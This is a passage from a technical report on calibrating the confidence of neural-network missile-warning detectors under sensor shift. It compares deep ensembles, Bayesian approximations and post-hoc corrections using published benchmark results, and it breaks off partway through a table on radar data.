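Finally, Abe and colleagues examined scores from 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A network's performance on familiar data largely predicted its performance on shifted data, and ensembles followed the same relationship. This held for accuracy, log loss, Brier score and a squared measure of calibration error. They still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training one large network to match them is not always easy, but they warn against assuming that an ensemble will solve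 dataset shift.

Later studies disagree about this. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Zhang and Bottou found in 2023 that an ensemble of small networks beat one larger network by a wide margin on shifted data but did about equally well on familiar data. This contradicts the relationship Abe and colleagues found, and Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025 with matched training steps. But Mandal and colleagues found in 2026 that training each member better helped more than adding members.

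None of these comparisons used missile data, so developers would have to run their own. They could train an ensemble and a single network with equal compute, leaving out the data from one existing satellite, and then compare the two on that satellite's tracks.

### Making members differ on purpose

If shared mistakes limit an ensemble, engineers might choose members that are less alike. The evidence that this helps under shift is mixed.

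Abe and colleagues built ensembles from networks with different architectures but similar accuracy, and found them no more robust than their performance on familiar data predicted. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared networks that differed only in their random start with others that differed in training method or dataset. The more the training differed, the less the networks' errors overlapped and the more accurate their ensemble became. The two findings are compatible because a more varied ensemble can be more accurate on both familiar and shifted data and still lose as much accuracy under shift.

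Wald and colleagues tried to make ensemble members differ by adding a training penalty that pushed the networks' internal representations apart. The representations became very different, but the overlap in errors fell only slightly. Another approach trains each new member on more of the examples that earlier members got wrong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* cautions that this can teach the new member further false patterns if few mistakes remain. A warning detector that makes a mistake once in several months would have few mistakes to learn from.

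Engineers could train one member mostly on tracks over ocean and another on tracks over bright cloud. The results for different datasets suggest that their errors would overlap less. But each member would learn from fewer launches, and having less data is probably why networks trained on random samples did worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' tests.

Reflected sunlight and a rocket plume contain different mixes of infrared wavelengths, so a glint that resembles a plume in one band may not in another. Ensemble members that each use a different band would therefore have different evidence, unlike the members in the experiments above. Simple averaging would waste some of that evidence, but multiplying the odds would overstate it, because both bands share a satellite, a viewing angle and ground software. A better method is to fit a logistic regression to the members' separate log-odds. This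 requires labelled launches, and engineers would have to refit the regression if a new sensor changed how the bands' errors overlap.

### Cost and cheaper variants

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the training, memory and computation of one. Running the members in parallel saves time but, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, does not reduce the total computation.

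The extra computation needed to run several networks is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a ground station. The Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month is one every seven minutes on average, and a network that classifies a few dozen features of a track is small. Even a burst of hundreds of tracks should take well under the two seconds that the Pentagon wants for its new alerts. The extra computation matters more for large networks that process raw images or run on board a satellite, where memory and power are limited.

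Some variants use fewer computing resources by sharing most of one network among the members. BatchEnsemble keeps one set of weights and gives each member a few numbers that rescale them. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical. On heavily corrupted images, a measure of disagreement among members was 0.176 for a deep ensemble and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble, whose calibration was close to that of a single network.

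Fredsgaard and Schmidt got better results by changing the starting values of the rescaling numbers. With random values of +1 and −1, the members disagreed with each other roughly as much as those of a deep ensemble, and the calibration error on familiar images was 0.020, against 0.014 for the deep ensemble. With starting values close to 1, the error was between 0.041 and 0.058. Anyone buying an ensemble that uses less compute than a deep ensemble should therefore ask for a measurement of how much its members disagree.

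*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) makes ensemble members from one trained network. The method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then adjusts the next layer so that the output on a calibration set stays almost the same. The members agree on familiar data and can differ elsewhere, and they need much less computation and storage than a deep ensemble. But they inherit whatever the original network learned, including its mistakes.

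Lehmann and colleagues built ensembles for satellite images from small classifiers that all used the output of one large pretrained model. Under heavy simulated cloud, ensembling improved calibration but left it poor. This may be partly because the classifiers shared the pretrained model.

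## Bayesian approximations

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of a few networks that each fit the training data well. Bayesian methods extend this idea by treating the weights as uncertain. They average predictions over all plausible settings of the weights, in proportion to how plausible each one is given the training data.

An engineer first chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before training. The usual choice for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after training:

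p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w)

Here w stands for all the weights and D for the training data. The prior is p(w), and p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in D. The probability that a new track x is real is the average over the posterior:

p(real | x, D) = ∫ p(real | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose weight settings with 70 percent of the posterior probability give a track a 99 percent chance of being a missile, and the rest give it 10 percent. The Bayesian average over all the settings is about 72 percent. An ordinary network would probably output 99 percent, because training with weight decay finds only the most probable setting.

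Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. The methods below differ mainly in how they find plausible weights.

### Four ways to approximate the average

#### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a different random set of the network's units for each example. Engineers normally turn it off once the network is in use. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout is mathematically equivalent to one kind of approximate Bayesian inference, and proposed leaving it on. The software runs each input through the network several times, switching off different units each time, and averages the results. Ten runs can give a reasonable estimate, and a network already trained with dropout needs no retraining.

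"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" reports a test on an image of a handwritten 1, rotated in steps to make 12 images. Each image went through a network 100 times, with a random part of the network switched off in each run. The network classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the rest as a 7. For the images it classified as a 5, the probabilities varied enormously between runs, which a single run would not have shown. But every run uses part of the same trained network, so all the runs can make the same mistake.

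#### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to fit. In the common "mean-field" version, each weight has its own normal distribution, independent of the others, so training must find a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. The software maximises

(average of ln p(D | w) over weights drawn from q) − KL(q, prior)

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior.

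Independent distributions cannot represent trade-offs between weights, such as when one can rise if another falls. Textbooks usually warn that this makes q too narrow, but *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) argues that it can also make predictions too uncertain.

#### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe three steps:

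1. Train the network as usual.
2. Measure the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from them.
3. Treat the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a covariance matrix Σ equal to the inverse of the curvature.

Where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights closely and the distribution is narrow. Where it is flat, the distribution is wide.

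The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. The last-layer form keeps the matrix smaller by treating only the final layer's weights as uncertain. If that layer has 100 weights, the matrix has 10,000 entries. Engineers can add this form to a finished detector if they have the training data and the outputs of the last hidden layer, so they cannot add it to a sealed product that reports only probabilities.

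#### Sampling

Sampling methods draw sets of weights from the posterior itself. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle sliding over a surface whose low points are the probable weights, and records its position at intervals. Given enough time, the recorded positions are samples from the posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics needs less computation. It adds random noise to ordinary training steps and saves the weights along the way.

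Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer image network to find out how a network behaves when the Bayesian average is nearly exact. They used 512 of Google's machine-learning processors, and the computation for CIFAR-10 was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the data. They did not propose the method for practical use.

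### What the Laplace formula does to an alarm

In the last-layer form, a track's log-odds have a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The mean is the log-odds that the ordinary network reports. The variance is φᵀΣφ, where φ is the list of outputs from the last hidden layer, so it differs from track to track. The average probability is approximately

p = sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where sigmoid is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. The larger the variance, the closer p is to 50 percent.

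In the running example, a track with a score of 5 on the noisier sensor has m = 4.91. The correct probability is 15 percent.

| Variance v | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% |
| 1.5 | 98.0% |
| 25 | 82% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 56% |

However large the variance, the averaged probability stays above 50 percent, because the distribution of the log-odds is symmetric around a positive mean m. For every setting of the weights that gives log-odds of m − e, an equally probable one gives m + e. Since sigmoid(m − e) = 1 − sigmoid(e − m), and m + e is larger than e − m, the two probabilities add up to more than 1. Their average is therefore above 50 percent. By the same argument, a track that starts below 50 percent stays below it.

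Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, count this as an advantage because the correction cannot reduce accuracy. For rare events, the correction pulls probabilities towards 50 percent, as a high temperature does. If every track had a variance of 25, the formula would be ordinary temperature scaling with T = 3.29, and the sum of the stated probabilities on the new sensor would rise from 25 to about 74 a month, compared with 5.4 real launches.

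A variance of 25 is also far larger than the method would produce. The example detector has only two weights, a slope and an intercept. If it learned them from 120,100 tracks that included 100 launches, and the prior is weak, the curvature of the loss gives a variance of about 1.5 at a score of 5. The detector would then report a launch probability of 98 percent. With 1,000 launches, the variance would be 0.15 and the reported probability 99.2 percent. The variance would be near 25 only if the training set had about six launches.

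More data from the old sensor therefore makes the Bayesian detector more confident in an answer that is wrong for the new sensor. The variance measures how well the old data determine the weights, and it does not include the possibility that a score of 5 means something else on the new sensor.

### A limit on confidence far from the data

Weight uncertainty does address another problem, which is that ReLU networks become more certain far from their training data. In the earlier example, an input multiplied by α had log-odds of 0.5α − 3. In the Laplace approximation, the standard deviation of the log-odds also grows in proportion to α. If it is 0.4α, the formula gives the following.

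| α | Ordinary network | With weight uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 68% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 40 | almost exactly 100% | 84% |
| no limit | 100% | 88% |

For large α, the 1 under the square root hardly matters, so α cancels and the ratio approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that such a limit exists for two-class ReLU networks, even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain. The limiting confidence can still be very close to 100 percent, because their bound depends on the smallest variance in Σ, which shrinks as training data accumulate.

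They tested the last-layer form on four two-class image tasks, then on random-noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. The table gives the average confidence in the predicted class.

| Task | Ordinary, familiar images | Ordinary, noise | Laplace, familiar images | Laplace, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% |
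| House numbers | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% |

Temperature scaling left confidence on the noise at 96 percent or more. The Laplace approximation lowered it, but also lowered confidence on familiar images by 19 to 28 points without changing any classification. Networks classify handwritten digits almost perfectly, so an average confidence of 79 percent on them is severe underconfidence. One reason is that Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior partly to lower the network's confidence on noise, and a wider prior lowers confidence on all inputs.

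Results on real photographs matter more for a new sensor. A network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 categories had an average confidence of 74.5 percent on photographs of scenes outside those categories, and the last-layer approximation lowered this to 57.4 percent. This improves on Hein and colleagues' training on noise images, which made no difference on photographs of unfamiliar objects. The last-layer approximation took 1.7 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for a Laplace approximation covering all the layers. It failed in one case, where a ten-class digit network remained 99.9 percent confident on noise multiplied by 2,000. The all-layer approximation reduced this to 55.6 percent.

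### Networks that measure distance

Another approach is to replace the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts by comparing a new input with known examples. An input that resembles none of them gets the prior's prediction with a large variance. Kristiadi and colleagues also tried this. Their CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell to 56.5 percent on strongly scaled noise but was 77.9 percent on the unfamiliar scenes, no better than the ordinary network's.

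A likely reason is that the Gaussian process receives only the outputs of the earlier layers, which can map an unfamiliar input onto nearly the same outputs as a familiar one. Later designs, such as the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, limit how far each layer can stretch or squeeze the distances between inputs, so inputs that differ in the raw data should stay apart in the last layer. Like density-aware calibration, these designs still cannot flag a new missile whose readings are almost identical to those from glare.

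The Gaussian process's prior also needs adjusting for rare events. By default it is centred on log-odds of zero, so a completely unfamiliar track gets a probability of 50 percent. If the prior is instead centred on the base-rate log-odds of −7.09, with a variance of 25, the average probability is still about 9 percent, over 100 times the base rate. This happens because a few settings of the weights give the track a large probability, and the many small probabilities cannot offset them. Engineers should lower the centre until the average probability equals the base rate.

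### When more exact inference does worse

Approximate Bayesian methods often do well on shifted data, but Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that exact inference did no better. They trained each method on CIFAR-10 without altered copies of the images, then tested it on clean images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
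|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Near-exact Bayesian inference | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |

Near-exact inference was the most accurate method on clean images and the least accurate on corrupted ones. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was level with that of ordinary training, and it did worse when the corruption was severe. On the most heavily pixelated images, it classified 44 percent correctly, compared with 69 percent for an ordinarily trained network.

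Calibration suffered less than accuracy. In a second study with a smaller network, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found that near-exact inference had better log loss and calibration error than ordinary training on average. But it was much worse than a deep ensemble under heavy corruption, and worse than ordinary training under the strongest pixelation and impulse noise.

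#### Pixels that are always blank

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explain the failure using images of handwritten digits, whose border pixels are always black and so have a value of zero. A weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore contain no information about the weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sample from the posterior gives the weight a random value.

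This is harmless while the pixel stays black. If noise gives it a nonzero value, every sampled network adds a random amount to its calculations. Averaging many samples does not remove the damage, because the later layers are nonlinear, so the random amounts do not simply cancel. Ordinary training avoids the problem because weight decay pushes a weight with no effect on the predictions towards zero, so the network ignores the pixel.

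The same thing happens whenever inputs have a fixed linear relationship in training. Suppose two inputs are always equal. The data then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its random prior value. If the inputs later diverge, the difference in weights affects the prediction. The researchers confirmed this by adding noise to digit images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise barely affected ordinary networks but made the Bayesian average much less accurate.

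Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the whole image, so no weight belongs to a single border pixel. They still have the same weakness when the pixels in each patch the filter covers have a fixed relationship to one another.

#### What this means for a new focal plane

An infrared satellite's focal plane is the array of elements that records the image. Suppose 1,000 elements of the old array always read zero, because they were defective or the optics never lit them, and each reads 0.5 on the new array. If the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the value Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used for digits, each unit in the first fully connected layer of a Bayesian network receives extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √1,000, or about 1.6, whereas an ordinary network with weight decay receives almost nothing extra.

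A detector that works on track features can have the same fault, less visibly. For example, two programs that compute a missile's brightness might always have agreed on the old satellite's data but disagree on the new one's. Engineers can check for this without labelled launches by using principal component analysis to find the directions in which the old data hardly vary, then measuring how much the new sensor's tracks vary along them. Inputs that were constant on the old sensor are best left out of the model until there is training data from the new one.

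The cheaper methods differ in how exposed they are:

- Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout build on ordinary training, so they mostly inherit its protection. That protection requires weight decay or small starting weights, because a weight that training never moves keeps its starting value.
- Mean-field variational inference is only partly protected. On digits with added noise, its accuracy was 62.5 percent, against 70.6 for ordinary training and 43.2 for near-exact inference. It can reproduce the fault fully for pixels that are always zero.
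- A last-layer Laplace approximation keeps the earlier layers at their trained values, so it ignores newly active elements. It does not add noise, but its variance will not rise to warn anyone either.

The problem is worse with few training examples, because they leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training images of digits, near-exact inference was 53.4 percent accurate and ordinary training 66.4 percent, but with 1,000 images they were equally accurate. An attack detector may have thousands of false tracks to learn from but only dozens of launches.

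#### A prior that matches the data

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a new prior for the first layer that doesn't use labels. Its variance in each direction is proportional to how much the training inputs vary in that direction, plus a small constant, so weights on blank pixels start close to zero and stay there.

On digits with added noise, this prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 percent. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it gave the only Bayesian version that consistently matched deep ensembles on log loss and calibration error. It did not help much when the corruption made whole digit images brighter, because adding a constant to every pixel shifts each filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior, which keeps this sum near zero, largely corrected the problem. A warmer telescope on a satellite could similarly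 raise every reading, but subtracting the background before classification would be a simpler fix.

Neither prior helps if the network has learned a false clue. When the researchers marked the training digits with pixels that revealed the right answer, and left those pixels out of the test digits, the data-matched prior gave no improvement. These pixels varied widely in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

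### The dispute over cold posteriors

A separate puzzle is that Bayesian networks often do better with a deliberately wrong posterior. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) raised the posterior to the power 1/T. This T changes the distribution over the weights and is unrelated to the temperature that divides a network's logits. Setting T to 0.1 makes the posterior too narrow, as if the network had been trained on ten copies of every example with the prior sharpened to match. Yet values below 1 improved accuracy, Brier score and calibration error on CIFAR-10, while the correct value, T = 1, did worse than one ordinary network.

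Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced most of this effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same images. When they turned augmentation off, the effect disappeared, and on film reviews T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss. *Priors Matter* (2025), which studies the effect in reinforcement learning, cites a different explanation, Aitchison's argument that the assumed model of how labels arise is wrong.

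Engineers building an attack detector will have few recorded launches, so they will find it hard to avoid augmenting them with altered copies. They should then choose the temperature T on held-back data instead of assuming T = 1. However, a cold posterior is not a remedy for a new sensor. In tests by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, it improved performance under several kinds of noise but worsened it under some other corruptions, with no significant gain on average.

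### Being uncertain about the sensor

Some recent work makes existing methods easier to use, such as *laplax* (2025), a software package that adds Laplace approximations to trained networks. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) instead let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training data, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. They train the method on small random samples of the old data, which imitate a range of possible shifts, and report much better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. Their method addresses covariate shift, but not changes in what a signal means.

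*Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that updates the distribution over a network's weights, including how the weights depend on each other, as new data arrive. In principle this suits a new sensor, because the old posterior can serve as the prior for the first labelled tracks. But a very narrow old posterior would make the detector slow to adapt, so engineers would have to widen it first.

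Of what Bayesian methods promise, the averaging rule holds up best, provided that it covers the right unknown. In the running example, the noise changed, while the weights were never in doubt. Suppose the software considers noise standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2 equally likely before seeing data from the new sensor. For a score of 5, these give probabilities of 99.3, 15 and 1.6 percent that the track is real. Bayes' rule also weights each noise level by how well it explains the score, and a score of 5 is much more common when the noise is high, since almost all tracks are false. The weighted average is 5 percent. It can fall below 50 percent because the software averages over noise levels that give the same score very different probabilities, rather than over a symmetric spread around the old answer.

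The estimate then improves without labels. After 100 more tracks, which arrive in about half a day, the spread of scores would typically favour the true level of 1.5 over 2 by about 1,000 to 1, and the reported probability would settle near 15 percent. The calculation assumes that noise affects real launches as much as false tracks, so it would not detect a shift to dimmer missile plumes, which leaves the false tracks unchanged.

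## How the methods compare in tests under shift

Several research groups have compared temperature scaling, ensembles and Bayesian approximations on data unlike the training data. None of these comparisons used missile-warning data. The largest used photographs and medical scans, and a few smaller ones used images closer to a warning sensor's, from radar, a robot's camera or infrared satellites.

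### Corrupted photographs and advertising data

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then altered the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each, which produced 80 altered test sets for each dataset. The table gives each method's median expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 sets, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

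| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
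| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well when the photographs changed little. On the quarter of the CIFAR-10 sets with the lowest errors, its ECE was at most 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble, but it lost this lead as the damage to the photographs grew. An engineer who compared the two methods only on an old sensor, or under mild disturbance, could therefore pick the one that does worse on a new sensor.

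Monte Carlo dropout had a median ECE close to the ensemble's, but it made the ImageNet network less accurate. Its median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.754, against 0.733 for the single network and 0.667 for the ensemble. These scores add up the squared errors over all the categories, so they are larger than those of a two-class detector. Variational inference on the last layer alone hardly changed calibration. Ovadia and colleagues did not test the Laplace approximation.

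They tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the gain. They also doubled the number of filters in a single network, which did not improve its accuracy or calibration under moderate or heavy corruption. This suggests that averaging several networks helps more than enlarging one, although Abe and colleagues later found that one wider network did as well as four small ones.

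The ranking of methods also depended on the dataset. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method before any shift, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin once the digits were strongly rotated or moved. On ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues had trouble getting variational inference to work.

Their test on advertising data is closer to a warning detector, because it has two classes and its inputs are tabular features. The task was to predict whether someone would click on an online advert, using 37 million records, about 25 percent of them clicks. To create a shift, the researchers replaced some of the category codes in each record with random ones. The table gives median results over different amounts of replacement. The last row gives the score of a forecaster that ignores the inputs and gives every advert a 25 percent chance of a click.

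| Method | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.097 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.829 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.100 | 0.552 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.577 |
| Always the base rate | 0 | 0.56 |

Temperature scaling made both log loss and ECE worse. A temperature above 1 normally lowers the log loss of an overconfident network, so the fitted temperature was probably below 1, which raises confidence on every input. The ensemble had a much lower log loss than the single network but a slightly higher ECE. It was the only method to beat the base-rate forecaster, and it did so narrowly. At the upper quartile of shift, every method had a higher log loss than that forecaster, so a detector under that much shift would give a commander worse probabilities than always reporting the base rate would.

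In another test, networks were trained to sort DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65 percent of the predictions they made with at least 90 percent confidence were correct. An attack detector would face a similar problem with a new type of missile or a new source of glare.

### New scanners, hospitals and places

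Photographs blurred by software are a poor imitation of images from a new sensor. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers shifts that occur in practice, using 420 networks trained on eight tasks.

| Task | Classes | What changed between training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
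| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, share of sick patients |
| Eye disease in diabetics | 5 | Camera, country, share of sick patients |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining method, hospital |
| Animals in wildlife-camera pictures | 182 | Place, share of each species |
| Two sets of everyday photographs | 17 and 30 | Subtypes within each category |
| Everyday objects | 345 | Photographs replaced by drawings, paintings or clip art |

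The mammography task isolates a change of sensor better than the other tasks. The researchers trained the networks on images from one scanner model, then tested them on images from five other scanner models and on a different image type from the original scanner.

#### Single networks

Networks that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. Pretraining seems to explain the difference, rather than size, because among networks trained from scratch the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. This matters for attack detectors because pretraining does not require labelled examples of missile launches.

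For corrections fitted after training, adding unrelated images to the calibration set helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every category. They then fitted a single temperature to the combined set. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like textures, and did at least as well as a more complicated method that calculates a separate temperature for each input.

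Using this recipe for an attack detector would introduce a serious error. With two classes, labelling the unrelated tracks "equally likely" gives each one a 50 percent chance of being a missile. The recipe would add 650 of them to a month's 6,500 tracks, and together they would count as 325 launches, while the real tracks contain about 5.4. Platt scaling fitted to this set would use a base rate of 4.6 percent instead of 0.083 percent. The unrelated tracks should be labelled with the true base rate, and the temperature should divide only the log of the likelihood ratio. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test that version.

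Density-aware calibration raises the temperature for inputs far from the training data. It substantially improved calibration on the mammograms, made it worse for some corrections on the tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks. The gain on mammograms is encouraging because that task involves a change of sensor, but it is a single case.

On five of the eight tasks, the methods that did better under shift tended to do worse on familiar data. This trade-off matters for missile warning because old and new satellites will operate together for years. A single correction chosen to handle a new satellite's data could make the probabilities for the old ones less reliable, so each sensor needs its own correction.

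#### Ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues then formed ensembles of three networks, chosen at random from those they had already trained. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whatever correction the researchers used. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models. Because the members could have different designs, these ensembles were probably more varied than the usual kind, which repeats one design.

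Adding unrelated images often made ensembles' calibration worse on both shifted and familiar data, probably because the images lower each member's confidence and averaging lowers it again.

The order of averaging and temperature scaling also mattered. Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, but fitting one temperature to the average was better on familiar data. Rahaman and Thiery had recommended averaging first because they found that the average of corrected members was underconfident. Their finding is consistent with the result under shift, since underconfidence on familiar data partly offsets the overconfidence that a shift causes in the members.

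The choice therefore depends on where the calibration tracks come from. If they all come from an old sensor, engineers should correct each member and then average. Once they have enough labelled tracks from the new sensor, they should fit the correction to the average, because those tracks show directly how confident the average should be.

Roschewitz and colleagues left Bayesian training methods out of their study. They refer readers to *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, a 2023 evaluation by Seligmann and colleagues, which they say found ensembling more robust under shift than any single Bayesian method.

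### Calibration during training

Another approach tries to calibrate the network in a single training run, so engineers don't have to hold back calibration data. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) treat the network's last layer as the correction and train it more slowly than the other layers. This is attractive when labelled launches are scarce.

On unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs, their method had a log loss of 1.08, compared with 1.78 for temperature scaling and 2.98 for no correction. They then tested the same networks on rotated pictures of house numbers and on corrupted versions of the two CIFAR collections. The table gives log loss, and its last row is the score of a forecaster that gives every category the same probability.

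| Method | Rotated house numbers | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.29 | 2.03 | 5.70 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.05 | 1.19 | 3.32 |
| Slower last layer | 2.43 | 1.57 | 2.88 |
| Label smoothing | 2.19 | 1.03 | 2.54 |
| Bayesian retraining of the last layers | 2.06 | 0.91 | 2.66 |
| Equal probabilities | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

The new method's advantage on familiar data did not fully carry over to shifted data. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it was 68.8 percent accurate, compared with 74.3 percent for an ordinary network. Its Brier score was 0.50, worse than the 0.45 obtained without correction. Kalampalikis and colleagues leave this kind of shift for further work.

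Temperature scaling can perform badly when the temperature was fitted on data from before the shift. On the rotated house numbers, the network still classified 47 percent of the images correctly, so its outputs contained useful information. But its log loss after temperature scaling was 3.05, worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10 percent.

Retraining the last layers with a Bayesian method gave the lowest log loss in two of the three columns. Ovadia and colleagues got weak results from last-layer methods, but their procedure was different. The newer method first trains the whole network, then freezes the early layers and trains the last ones again. On unaltered CIFAR-100, it classified only 53 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 65 percent for the ordinary network.

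Matrix scaling, the most flexible correction in the study, did better on corrupted CIFAR-10 than any method in the table, with a log loss of 0.84, but its fitting procedure failed on CIFAR-100. The study did not include an ensemble.

Label smoothing, which replaces each training label of 1 or 0 with a slightly less extreme number, did well in all three tests. Roschewitz and colleagues also had good results when they combined it with a penalty on very confident predictions. At the smoothing strength they used, a two-class detector would learn to assign a launch probability of 97.5 percent to a real launch and 2.5 percent to a false track.

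For a warning detector, 2.5 percent is 30 times the base rate. A network that learned the smoothed labels perfectly would give even the most obvious false track that probability, and its probabilities for a month of 6,500 tracks would add up to about 168 launches instead of 5.4. Engineers can correct this after training, but they should not use the detector's raw probabilities.

### Radar images of vehicles

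Ground radars provide the second kind of evidence in American missile warning. The closest published tests on radar data use images of parked military vehicles from a collection called MSTAR. A radar of the kind carried on aircraft builds each image from echoes received along its path, and a network then identifies the vehicle.

In *Feedback-Assisted Automatic Target and Clutter Discrimination Using a Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network* (2022), researchers from the University of Pretoria, South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research and the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried to transfer such a network to another radar. They used variational inference to train it on vehicles from MSTAR and empty terrain from four scenes that a different sensor had recorded elsewhere. They then searched each scene for vehicles with a network that had not been trained on that scene.

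On two example images, the Bayesian network was less confident than an ordinary one. It was also less accurate on MSTAR, at 93.1 percent compared with 96.8 percent for the ordinary network. It still made some mistakes with high certainty on the new scenes. The researchers trained it on those mistakes in a second round, at a much lower learning rate. Recall, the share of vehicles found, rose by 11.8 percent, and the false positive rate fell by 7.08 percent.

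This is evidence that a small amount of labelled data from a new sensor can improve detection. It is weaker evidence that such data improves calibration, because the researchers measured detection, not calibration error. Training only on mistakes distorts the ratio of real to false examples, so a detector updated this way needs its probabilities corrected again.

Two features of the experiment are warnings for anyone building an attack detector:

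- All the vehicles in the first round of training came from one radar and all the empty terrain from another. A network can partly solve such a task by learning to tell the radars apart. The same trap awaits engineers who combine launches from an old satellite with the plentiful false tracks from a new one.
- The network's uncertainty was highest over the vehicles themselves. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a person, which the researchers suggest, would therefore withhold automatic decisions on many of the real targets.

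Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, measured calibration on MSTAR. They trained three networks on images taken with the radar looking down at 15 degrees and tested them on images taken at 17 or 30 degrees. They compared temperature scaling with Gaussian-process corrections, which use the outputs of each network's inner layers to predict the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The table gives ECE, with the best of several Gaussian-process versions in the last column.

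| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Gaussian process, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
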